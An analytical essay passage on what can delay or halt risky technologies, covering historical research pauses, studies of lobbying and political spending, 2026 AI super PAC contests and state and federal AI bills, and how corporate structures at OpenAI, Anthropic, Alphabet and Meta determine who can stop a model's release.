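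| CFCs, 1974 | An industry over 40 years old | More than a decade of resistance, then a worldwide phase-out | Stronger evidence; profitable substitutes |
| Solar geoengineering, 2022 | Very little | Private money arrived anyway, but no large-scale deployment | Governments have not yet agreed to buy it |

Recombinant DNA and leaded petrol fit the rule best, though less well than they seem to. The companies paused sales of leaded petrol for longer than the scientists paused their experiments. The bigger difference came afterwards, when a public funder enforced the rules on recombinant DNA, while the companies themselves took over the study of lead.

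The other cases don't support the rule. The unions' lawsuit and the non-use proposal both came early, but neither kept private investors out. CFCs and the cancelled reactors show that a technology can slow down or disappear after investors have spent heavily on it. In the plant example, if the remaining cost rises from $1 billion to more than $3 billion, the owners should stop, however much they have already spent.

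Other early calls also failed. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep their nuclear fission research secret, when hardly anyone had invested in it. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway, partly because they feared someone else would publish first. In 2012 an American businessman dumped iron into the sea off western Canada to make plankton grow, although governments had agreed years earlier to restrict such experiments. *Trust in Science* compares the 1974 letter with a 2015 call to hold off on editing the genes of human embryos for pregnancy. Most scientists complied, but He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist with modest funds, broke the pause and announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018.

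Some late calls to stop a programme have succeeded. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, which was more than 25 years old. The treaty banning such weapons came into force on March 26, 1975, a month after the Asilomar conference (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The Soviet Union signed it but secretly expanded its own programme. In 1971 Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner because of its expense, noise and possible damage to the atmosphere. The project had already cost about $1 billion, and Boeing couldn't afford to finish it alone. Britain and France kept funding Concorde, which began carrying passengers in 1976.

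A better rule would include how many people can go ahead without permission, and who pays them. Few laboratories could do recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, and most of them depended on the same funder. A balloon of sulphur dioxide or a shipload of iron needs no such funder, so calling for a pause early doesn't help much. When a technology is very expensive, a few resource holders can stop it even at a late stage, as Congress did with the airliner. Early timing still helps, because it lowers the cost of agreeing. (Anthropic's six-week delay in 2026 also came before the training run it postponed.)

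It also helps if the owners have something else to sell. Du Pont could make money from substitutes for CFCs, and Genentech could use artificial genes, but General Motors had no patent on alcohol. These are only three companies, and each had other reasons for what it did.

A public funder can stop a technology only while nobody else is willing to pay for it. In 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. Three years later California's voters approved $3 billion in bonds for stem-cell research, and the work continued with the state's money. The same could happen with solar geoengineering if governments follow the non-use proposal and end public research but don't ban private work. Companies like Stardust would then control more of the research, and there would be fewer independent scientists to check their claims.

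## Political spending and the rules on speed

A law can stop everyone in a country from deploying a risky technology, which a cut in public funding cannot do. Investors in the technology therefore have a reason to spend money on politics. It is hard to tell whether this spending changes the law, because donors often support politicians who already agree with them.

### Whose preferences become law

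The best-known evidence comes from *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014). Gilens and Page used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about whether Americans favoured a particular change in federal policy, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. They estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people at the 90th percentile of income, whose households earned about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. They then counted the powerful interest groups on each side.

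Taken separately, the views of middle-income people, affluent people and interest groups each predicted what the government did. When Gilens and Page put all three into one statistical model, the coefficient for middle-income people fell from 0.64 to 0.03, while the one for affluent people fell only from 0.81 to 0.76. In this model, a change had an 18% chance of adoption if one in five affluent people supported it and a 45% chance if four in five did. Support among middle-income people made almost no difference. A change had a 16% chance if five interest groups strongly opposed it and none favoured it, and a 47% chance if the groups strongly favoured it.

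The main difficulty is that affluent and middle-income people usually want the same things. Bashir (2015) tested the method on simulated data in which middle-income people had a little over half as much influence as affluent people. In more than 20% of trials, the method wrongly estimated middle-income people's influence at about zero.

*When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, looks only at whether affluent and middle-income Americans got the policies they wanted. Majorities of both groups agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 questions. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 98 times and the middle 87 times, a difference of one policy every two years. The government made 37% of the changes that only the affluent favoured and 26% of those that only the middle favoured.

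Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, argues that even where the middle and the affluent support a policy to different degrees, the outcome is about what it would be if politicians listened only to the middle, because the policies most popular with one group are usually the most popular with the other. Gilens objected in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, and found that the affluent were twice as likely to see policies they strongly favoured adopted. Enns (2015) replied in *Reconsidering the Middle* that this result came from 5.1% of the data, or about 20 policies. *The Party or the Purse?* (Lax, Phillips and Zelizer, 2019), a study of 49 Senate votes, also concluded that earlier research had overstated the influence of the affluent.

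The critics are more convincing about middle-income voters, but neither side measured the effect of money. Households earning $146,000 a year don't own AI companies, and pollsters rarely ask how long a developer should test a model. The finding about interest groups is more relevant, and the critics mostly don't address it. However, it may partly reflect groups choosing to support changes that were likely to pass anyway.

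The 185 disagreements also show how much easier it is to block a change than to make one, since the government left the policy as it was in 125 of them. The effect on speed depends on existing law. If Congress does nothing, a drug company still has to wait for a regulator's approval before it can sell a new medicine, but an AI developer in the United States can release its model because it needs no such approval.

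### What lobbying buys

Gilens and Page cite a study in which Frank Baumgartner and colleagues examined 98 issues that interest groups lobbied Congress about. The side with more resources did only modestly better.

In a 2016 study, the economist Karam Kang examined all federal energy legislation in the Congress of 2007 and 2008, along with the energy industry's lobbying on it. She estimated that lobbying had a very small effect on the chance that a policy became law, but that companies still earned an average return of over 130% on the money they spent.

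The two results are compatible because laws can be worth so much. Suppose a rule would cost an industry $1 billion. Lowering the rule's chance of passing by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $1 million, so the industry would make a good return by spending $400,000 on it. An AI company could have sound financial reasons to lobby against every safety bill even if it almost never changed the outcome. Kang's figures depend on her model of how companies decide what to spend. Energy companies also often lobby against each other, which may reduce each company's effect.

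### State laws and attempts to override them

California came closest to enacting a law that would have directly slowed the release of AI models. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and required them to be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. After winning some amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, saying it regulated models based on their size rather than their use.

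The companies had failed to stop the bill in the legislature, so their influence there was limited. Once it passed, opponents needed to persuade only Newsom, who could veto it. The companies may have persuaded him, but several members of Congress from his own party had also asked him for a veto.

Later state laws have done less to control speed. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't forbid a release. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of severe harm, but the final version dropped the ban. xAI and the US Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and the state replaced it before any court ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State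 AI* (2026) quotes a privacy group's complaint that the replacement removed many testing requirements. This pattern is consistent with industry influence, though governors may also have worried about losing jobs or fighting long court cases.

*Pre-emption* means that a federal law overrides state laws. In 2025 large technology companies lobbied Congress to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 against it. That December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also cut off some broadband funds from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's. Neither the order nor the statement is a statute, and a court could reject the reasoning behind them.

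In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a more limited proposal, a draft AI framework that would have overridden some state laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In a later debate, a Republican legislator from Utah objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

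The industry has therefore done better at weakening state bills than at getting Congress to override them. This is consistent with blocking legislation being easier than passing it, since Congress would have to pass a new law to pre-empt the states.

### Two networks of super PACs

A *super PAC* is a committee that may spend unlimited money on American elections if it doesn't coordinate with a candidate's campaign. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national set of rules. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that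 Anthropic's chief executive gave Public First $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions more to a related non-profit, on condition that the money not go to elections. Such a condition has limited effect because a gift for other purposes frees other donors' money for campaigns.

The side that wanted stricter rules spent more. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent over $63 million, by its own count, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Official filings give lower figures. Sledge calculated from them that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. Stan cites a tracker that found AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in the whole election. The groups' own totals probably include issue advertising and other costs that they don't have to report as spending on a particular race.

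These sums also leave out most of what AI investors spent on politics. Musk, who controls xAI, put more than $445 million into the election, according to NDTV Profit. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in all, mainly to Republicans. These donors have many other interests, so not all of this money can be counted as spending on AI policy.

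### Winning and backing winners

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 won, while Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won. Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, which could explain its higher win rate. A group that backed 40 candidates who each had a 95% chance of winning and eight who each had a 50% chance would expect 42 winners even if its money had no effect.

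Contested races are a better test, but Sledge found that, by late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. The next table lists some races in which money might have changed the result, using figures from Stan, Miller and colleagues, NDTV Profit, UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, and Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

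| Candidate | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, Democrat, New York | Over $8.1 million against him from Leading the Future; about $15 million for him from Public First | Lost the primary |
| Valerie Foushee, Democrat, North Carolina | Over $1.6 million for her from Public First | Narrowly won the primary |
| Darline Graham, Republican, South Carolina | $4.8 million for her from committees linked to Leading the Future | Lost the general election |
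| Aaron Flint, Republican, Montana | $590,428 for him from Leading the Future; over $1 million against him from Guardrails Alliance, a group critical of AI | Lost the general election |
| Laurie Buckhout, Republican, North Carolina | Over $500,000 for her from Leading the Future | Won the primary, lost the general election |
| Jared Moskowitz, Democrat, Florida | Over $300,000 for him from Leading the Future, during the primaries | Won the general election |

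Foushee's race is the most plausible case of AI money changing a result, because she won so narrowly. In the general election, a national swing to the Democrats probably mattered much more than either network did. Graham lost a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024, and Republicans backed by Public First lost too.

Earlier research suggests that campaign money has more effect in primaries. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact in general elections changes almost nobody's choice of candidate. They did find effects in primaries, where voters know less about the candidates and can't choose by party. Leading the Future concentrated on primaries for much the same reason, according to UA.News. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* describes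 successes in Texas and Illinois. Leading the Future spent over $1 million in Illinois to help Melissa Bean beat several Democrats to her left, but without a poll from before the advertisements, we can't tell whether she needed the help.

The two networks spent $21.3 million on the Bores race, 42% of their total spending on primaries. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, and Leading the Future had singled him out. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. If Leading the Future wanted a friendlier congressman, it gained little. It may have wanted to warn other politicians instead. Sacha Haworth, who runs a group critical of the technology industry, said that it meant to intimidate lawmakers out of "sticking their necks out on AI safety", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Such an effect would be very hard to measure, because it would consist of bills that lawmakers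 chose not to introduce.

The attack also caused problems for its funders. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman cancelled a second donation of $25 million, and the investor Ron Conway said he would give no more. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Helping a candidate win also does not guarantee their support on policy. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then backed state AI rules that its donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Democrat from Utah and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails after he won. These could be exceptions, but they make the number of winners an even poorer measure of influence.

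### After the midterms

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the election gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won a House seat with help from Public First. In exit polls, two thirds of voters said they expected AI to do society more harm than good, and 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

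A bill needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and Congress would need two thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026) therefore expects more investigations than laws. Leading the Future's spokesman also pointed to the 60-vote requirement. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the threat of a veto could produce lighter rules that address the main concerns. Opponents of strict rules can therefore block a law even after losing an election badly, as long as 41 senators or the president side with them.

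The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced with Trahan in June, may be the bill with the best prospects. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would require audits and incident reports and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Unlike California's law, it could therefore stop a company from deploying a model.

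The election seems to have changed what supporters of regulation ask for. In November Trahan began rewriting the bill so that it would override only state laws weaker than its own rules. Obernolte has not yet agreed. More ambitious bills would pause advanced development until a new safety agency exists, or require every covered system to have an off switch. Some of Amodei's proposals would also need an act of Congress.

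We can't attribute this change to Public First's money. Most Democrats who won had no help from the group, and voters had turned against data centres for reasons such as household electricity bills. Public First did help elect a few people who know how to write AI laws, and that skill may matter more than their votes.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Some critics think that political spending in favor of caution is really meant to shut out competitors. In 1971 the economist George Stigler made the more general argument that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear for this purpose.

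The charge has some economic basis, because large companies can spread the cost of compliance over more revenue. Suppose audits and reports cost a developer $20 million a year. That is 4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.04% for one that earns $50 billion.

Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported SB 53, which exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from most of its requirements. His reply is convincing about small start-ups but less so about developers just above that threshold, which are more likely to become serious rivals.

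The behaviour of the other large companies is stronger evidence against the charge. OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047, which they should have welcomed if strict rules were mainly a way to protect leading developers. Opponents of regulation also appeal to the interests of small firms. Keith reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argues that differing state laws are especially expensive for them. That supports a single national standard, but not any particular level of strictness.

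Anthropic may still expect to gain from rules that slow its rivals, much as Du Pont expected to profit from a limit on CFCs. That would be a reason to check the details of any law it supports, such as who has to pay for audits. The law could still do good, as the limit on CFCs helped the ozone layer regardless of Du Pont's motives.

### The government as customer and gatekeeper

A government can also influence developers through what it buys, without passing a law. In February 2026 Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also labelled the company a supply chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors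 the dispute could damage its reputation whatever the courts decided, and could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection.

The courts have disagreed about whether this was unlawful retaliation. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic and found that the government had violated the company's right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court upheld the supply-chain label, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

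The dispute concerned how the military could use Anthropic's models, not how quickly the company released them. But a large customer still penalized a developer for limiting deployment, which may make other companies more reluctant to refuse similar demands. The penalty did not prevent Anthropic from raising $81 billion from investors or later announcing its six-week delay.

Export controls let the government restrict sales of chips, a key input to AI development. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. The timing suggests that lobbying helped change the policy. By May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to records that Lau and colleagues describe. None had shipped by then, so the change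 had not yet given Chinese developers more computing power. Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China.

More sales would probably speed up AI development in China. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, they could also make the leading American companies less careful, because a smaller lead gives them less room for precautions. In November politicians from both parties pushed to add tighter controls to the annual defence bill, so Nvidia may lose what it gained.

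The White House has asked less of the developers themselves. In September 2026 Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, signed an accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. The accord is voluntary, and Trump described it only as morally binding. But companies may still hesitate to break a promise to a government that buys their products and controls exports of the chips they use or sell.

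## Company documents: who can speed up or stop an AI developer

Laws and large customers limit an AI developer from outside. Inside the company, the charter determines who appoints the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive, and sometimes who can halt a release. But legal power is not always enough. OpenAI's directors had clear authority to dismiss their chief executive in 2023, yet they could not make the dismissal last.

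### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money and pay them a capped return, and the non-profit's board kept control. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023 but had no seat on the board. In its agreement with investors, OpenAI advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They told Microsoft only minutes before they told the public. No investor had a vote that could reverse the decision, but Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

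Microsoft and OpenAI's staff brought Altman back. Microsoft offered to hire him and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to run a new research group. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. They said Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone. Many employees also had money at stake, because the venture fund Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value at the start of the year. The sale was in doubt while Altman was out, and went ahead after he returned.

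OpenAI's directors could legally have refused to take Altman back. But they would probably have been left with few employees, while Microsoft, which already had a licence to OpenAI's technology, carried on the work with the people who had left. Keeping Altman out might therefore not have slowed AI development for long, and the non-profit would have lost its say over it.

It's hard to tell how much the share sale mattered. Many employees admired Altman, and the directors had explained very little. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four who voted to dismiss him, signed the letter too.

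The motive for the dismissal is also disputed. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI afterwards, said the board had not acted over a specific disagreement about safety. An independent review also blamed a breakdown in trust rather than safety concerns (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*), but OpenAI published only a summary of it. Helen Toner, another of the four directors, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In a 2025 deposition for a lawsuit by Elon Musk, Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had written for the directors, which accused Altman of a pattern of lying. The memo relied heavily on what one other executive had told him.

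These accounts may all be true. Directors who don't trust what they hear about safety tests can't judge whether a release is safe, even if they don't object to any particular release. The episode is good evidence that staff and a large investor can undo a board's decision. But the board wasn't trying to delay a product, so the episode is only indirect evidence of how they would respond to a pause.

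### OpenAI's new structure

Investors then pressed OpenAI to become a more ordinary company. In October 2024 they invested $6.6 billion on terms that let them ask for it back if OpenAI didn't restructure within two years. SoftBank, which led a $40 billion round in 2025, could cut the round to $20 billion if the restructuring wasn't complete by the end of that year.

OpenAI first proposed that the non-profit own shares but give up control. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, oversee charities and could have challenged this in court. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would keep control.

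OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 gave each side part of what it wanted. Investors got ordinary shares with no cap on their returns. Microsoft received about 27% of the company, and OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's computing services. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has a 26% stake, and Stokel-Walker reports that it can appoint and remove every director of the business.

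The attorneys general also set conditions on safety. When the company's directors decide a safety or security question, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board.

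These powers are stronger than any an outside shareholder has, but they have no effect unless someone decides to use them. Under OpenAI's rules, the chief executive or his delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and a model they approve is released unless the committee intervenes. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where, as the law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

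The committee may find its power easier to use than the old board did. Employees who threatened to resign when the board dismissed Altman would have less reason to resign over a three-month delay to a release. But they could make a similar threat if a long halt lowered the value of their shares.

Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and given it about $38 million, tried to stop the restructuring. In February 2025 he and other investors offered $97.4 billion for the assets the non-profit controlled, and the board refused. This time the board could use its power with little trouble, since Altman and most of the staff supported it. Musk had also sued, arguing that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. A judge declined to block the restructuring before a trial, and in May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late. The verdict left the new structure in place but did not settle whether OpenAI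 had broken its promises.

### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic's prospectus divides control among five classes of shares.

| Holder | Votes | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Seven co-founders (one Class F share) | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of three directors | Cannot elect or remove the trust's directors |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (one Class T share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No vote on general matters |
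| Public shareholders and others (Class A) | 49.9% on general matters | Outvoted whenever most of the founders agree |
| Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google (Class N) | None, except where the law requires it | Shares generally gain votes only when sold to an unrelated buyer |
| Employees other than the founders (Class E) | Certain limited matters | No claim on profits |

Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four of them can normally direct all 50.1%. Lichtenberg explains that if no majority agrees, the share's votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Public shareholders would then decide. This can't happen if all seven founders vote yes or no, but it could if one left and the others split three to three.

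The founders can't use this share to dismiss the four directors chosen by the trust, and those four can outvote the other three. The trustees could therefore stop the company indirectly, by appointing directors who favour a pause. Those directors could order one or replace the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The trustees can't do either themselves. As Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, the prospectus states that they have no authority over strategy or daily management.

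The prospectus is less clear about who decides whether to release a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who studies AI, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement that the board make that decision. OpenAI's arrangements are more specific, since they name a committee that can block a release.

The trust can also lose its board majority by leaving a seat empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by loops (2026), a writer on the forum LessWrong, describes the board before the listing. One of the four directors chosen by the trust had resigned in May, and by early October the trust had not replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with Amodei entitled to break most ties. He probably could not have broken a tie over his own dismissal, because of his conflict of interest. But in a vote on a contested release, the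 trust would have lacked the majority it was entitled to.

The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so they do not profit from a faster release. They include former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the head of a global health charity. The trustees elect their own successors. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. The founders helped choose the first trustees, so the trust may be more inclined than a complete outsider to agree with the founders.

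According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This would fit Anthropic's 2023 description of provisions that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The provisions were meant to guard against a trust that behaved badly, but shareholders could also use them against a trust that ordered an unpopular pause. Employees would then have a formal version of the influence that OpenAI's staff had in 2023.

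The terms barely changed between October and the share sale in November. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, kept the founders' 50.1% and the trust's board majority. Under the amendment, the employees' shares would be created just before the sale was completed, rather than on completion. Libnanews' *Anthropic* describes the same division of power in the final prospectus and explains how the founders' share can end. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which the company takes back the share without payment. The trust would then keep its four directors, and ordinary shareholders would elect the other three.

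According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would also divide at that point into three groups with three-year terms. A hostile buyer therefore could not replace all the directors at one meeting. In this way, the founders have tried to limit investors' influence even after their own departure.

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation does less to force caution than the name suggests. Delaware law doesn't specify how much weight directors should give to shareholders' returns, the company's public purpose and the people it affects. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, so someone harmed by an AI model could not sue on this ground without owning shares. At a listed company, those suing need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. That was about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offer price of $83. The law lets directors give up profit for safety, but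 also gives them wide freedom to decide that moving quickly serves the public. On safety questions, OpenAI's directors have less freedom because the attorneys general told them to ignore profit.

### Alphabet and Meta

At Alphabet and Meta, the founders control the election of the whole board. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have just over half of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, through shares with ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes at Meta.

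In 2024, shareholders of both companies voted on whether to ask for a yearly report on the risks of misinformation from generative AI. Apple and Netflix, which have no controlling founder, faced proposals for reports on how they used AI and what ethical guidelines they followed.

| Company, 2024 | Votes in favour | In favour without the founders' shares |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | About 17% | About 54% |
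| Alphabet | About 18% | More than a third |
| Apple | About 38% | No controlling founder |
| Netflix | About 43% | No controlling founder |

The third column assumes the founders voted against. For Meta, it uses the ratio between the two totals in the 2026 vote, when Zuckerberg's shares were a similar proportion of the votes cast. For Alphabet, it assumes every share voted. If some outside shareholders didn't vote, support among those who did was higher than the column shows.

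Zuckerberg's votes therefore probably defeated the Meta proposal in 2024. But the proposals at Apple and Netflix failed without a founder's help, and the two AI proposals at Meta in 2026 would have failed even without Zuckerberg's votes. The questions differed from year to year, so the lower support in 2026 may not mean investors had become less worried about AI.

None of these proposals would have slowed a release. Most asked for reports or oversight, and such votes are usually only advisory. But a report can make a danger harder to ignore, and Meta has already paid for resisting shareholders on another danger, children's safety. After years of opposing shareholders who raised the issue at its annual meetings, it agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. In that case, the outside shareholders wanted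 more caution than the founder did, and they lost.

### Computing contracts and the need for money

Even a founder who can't be outvoted can run out of money. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It had also committed to spend about $895.4 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. The contracts include at least $110 billion with Amazon, running to 2036, and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, the AI business of Musk's SpaceX.

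The share sale has made the first few years much easier. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that its banks had bought all the extra shares available to them. At $83 a share, the company received about $92 billion from the public offering, before fees, and $26 billion from a private sale to companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet. Added to the September figure, that makes almost $250 billion, more than three times what it must pay for computing and other commitments in the next year.

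The later payments are harder to cover. If Anthropic had to pay the other $826 billion evenly over the following nine years, it would owe about $92 billion a year. Its revenue at the end of October was running at about $81 billion a year, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026), and it also has salaries and other costs to pay. So it needs much more revenue or more money from investors.

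Fixed bills affect long pauses much more than short ones. Under the waiting rule, a bill that the company must pay whether it releases now or later doesn't change which is better. Anthropic could delay training for six weeks and still pay its suppliers, using the rented computers to serve customers or study safety in the meantime. But if a pause lasted three years and customers moved to a rival's newer models, the company would still owe the bills while its revenue fell, and it might have to resume work to raise money. A pause that also bound its rivals would be less dangerous financially, because customers would have no newer model to move to.

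Announced totals can also shrink. In November 2025 Altman put OpenAI's computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, around 70 times its yearly revenue at the time. A few months later the company gave investors a target of about $600 billion by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, but they suggest that some of the announced spending is not a fixed obligation. A safety pause would cost a developer less if its contracts let it postpone purchases than if they required it to pay for unused computers.

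Suppliers often invest in the companies they supply. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft (*Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI*, Business Standard, 2025). A developer that depends on such deals has a reason to keep expanding, because its partners invest partly to win its business.

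But the same supplier may care more about its shares. Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, while its contract with Anthropic is worth roughly $11 billion a year, only part of which is profit. If Amazon thought that releasing an unsafe model might cut Anthropic's value by a fifth, it would have a financial reason to accept a delay that cost it a year of sales to Anthropic. SpaceXAI differs because it sells its own models. It would lose revenue if a pause led Anthropic to buy less computing power, but it might win some of Anthropic's customers.

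Customers have some influence too. Anthropic's five largest brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none brought in more than 10%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Anthropic could afford to lose one of them over a late model, but if all five threatened to leave, their demands would be much harder to refuse.

### What staff and founders can sell

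Employees who own shares have a reason to care about the price on the day they can sell. At Anthropic, most existing shareholders have to wait up to 180 days after the listing to sell, and the founders and other large holders up to a year. The Tech Portal reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day.

Stein's model gives a rough estimate of how much this might matter. With the values used earlier, a manager who planned to sell 10% of her shares at today's price would require a return of about 34% on an investment, so she would skip the year of tests. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the founders sold more than 23 million shares in the offering, about 1.4% of the 1.7 billion that Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists for them. At 1.4%, the model gives a required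 return of about 13%, close to the true discount rate of 10%, so the founders would wait for the tests.

Employees don't choose the release date, although the calculation assumes they do. Their influence comes from their ability to leave, as it did at OpenAI. Leaving can be expensive for employees with many unsold shares, particularly if some haven't vested. After the waiting periods end, they will be freer to resign over a reckless release or a pause they think pointless.

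Each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price. Each has pledged to give away 80%, which would leave about $4 billion before tax. The pledge weakens the personal motive to hurry but doesn't remove it, since a founder who wants to fund medical research, for example, can give more if the shares rise.

Giving away the shares wouldn't reduce the founders' control. Lichtenberg notes that a founder can donate 98% of their shares and keep a say over the 50.1%. They could end up with much less money at risk than most controlling shareholders, and so less to gain from haste but also less money to lose from a disaster.

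### Caution or the founders' judgement

Founder control makes a pause easier if the founders want one and investors don't, but harder if investors are more cautious than the founders, as Meta's shareholders were about children's safety. Much the same share structure can therefore slow a developer down or speed it up, depending on what the founders believe.

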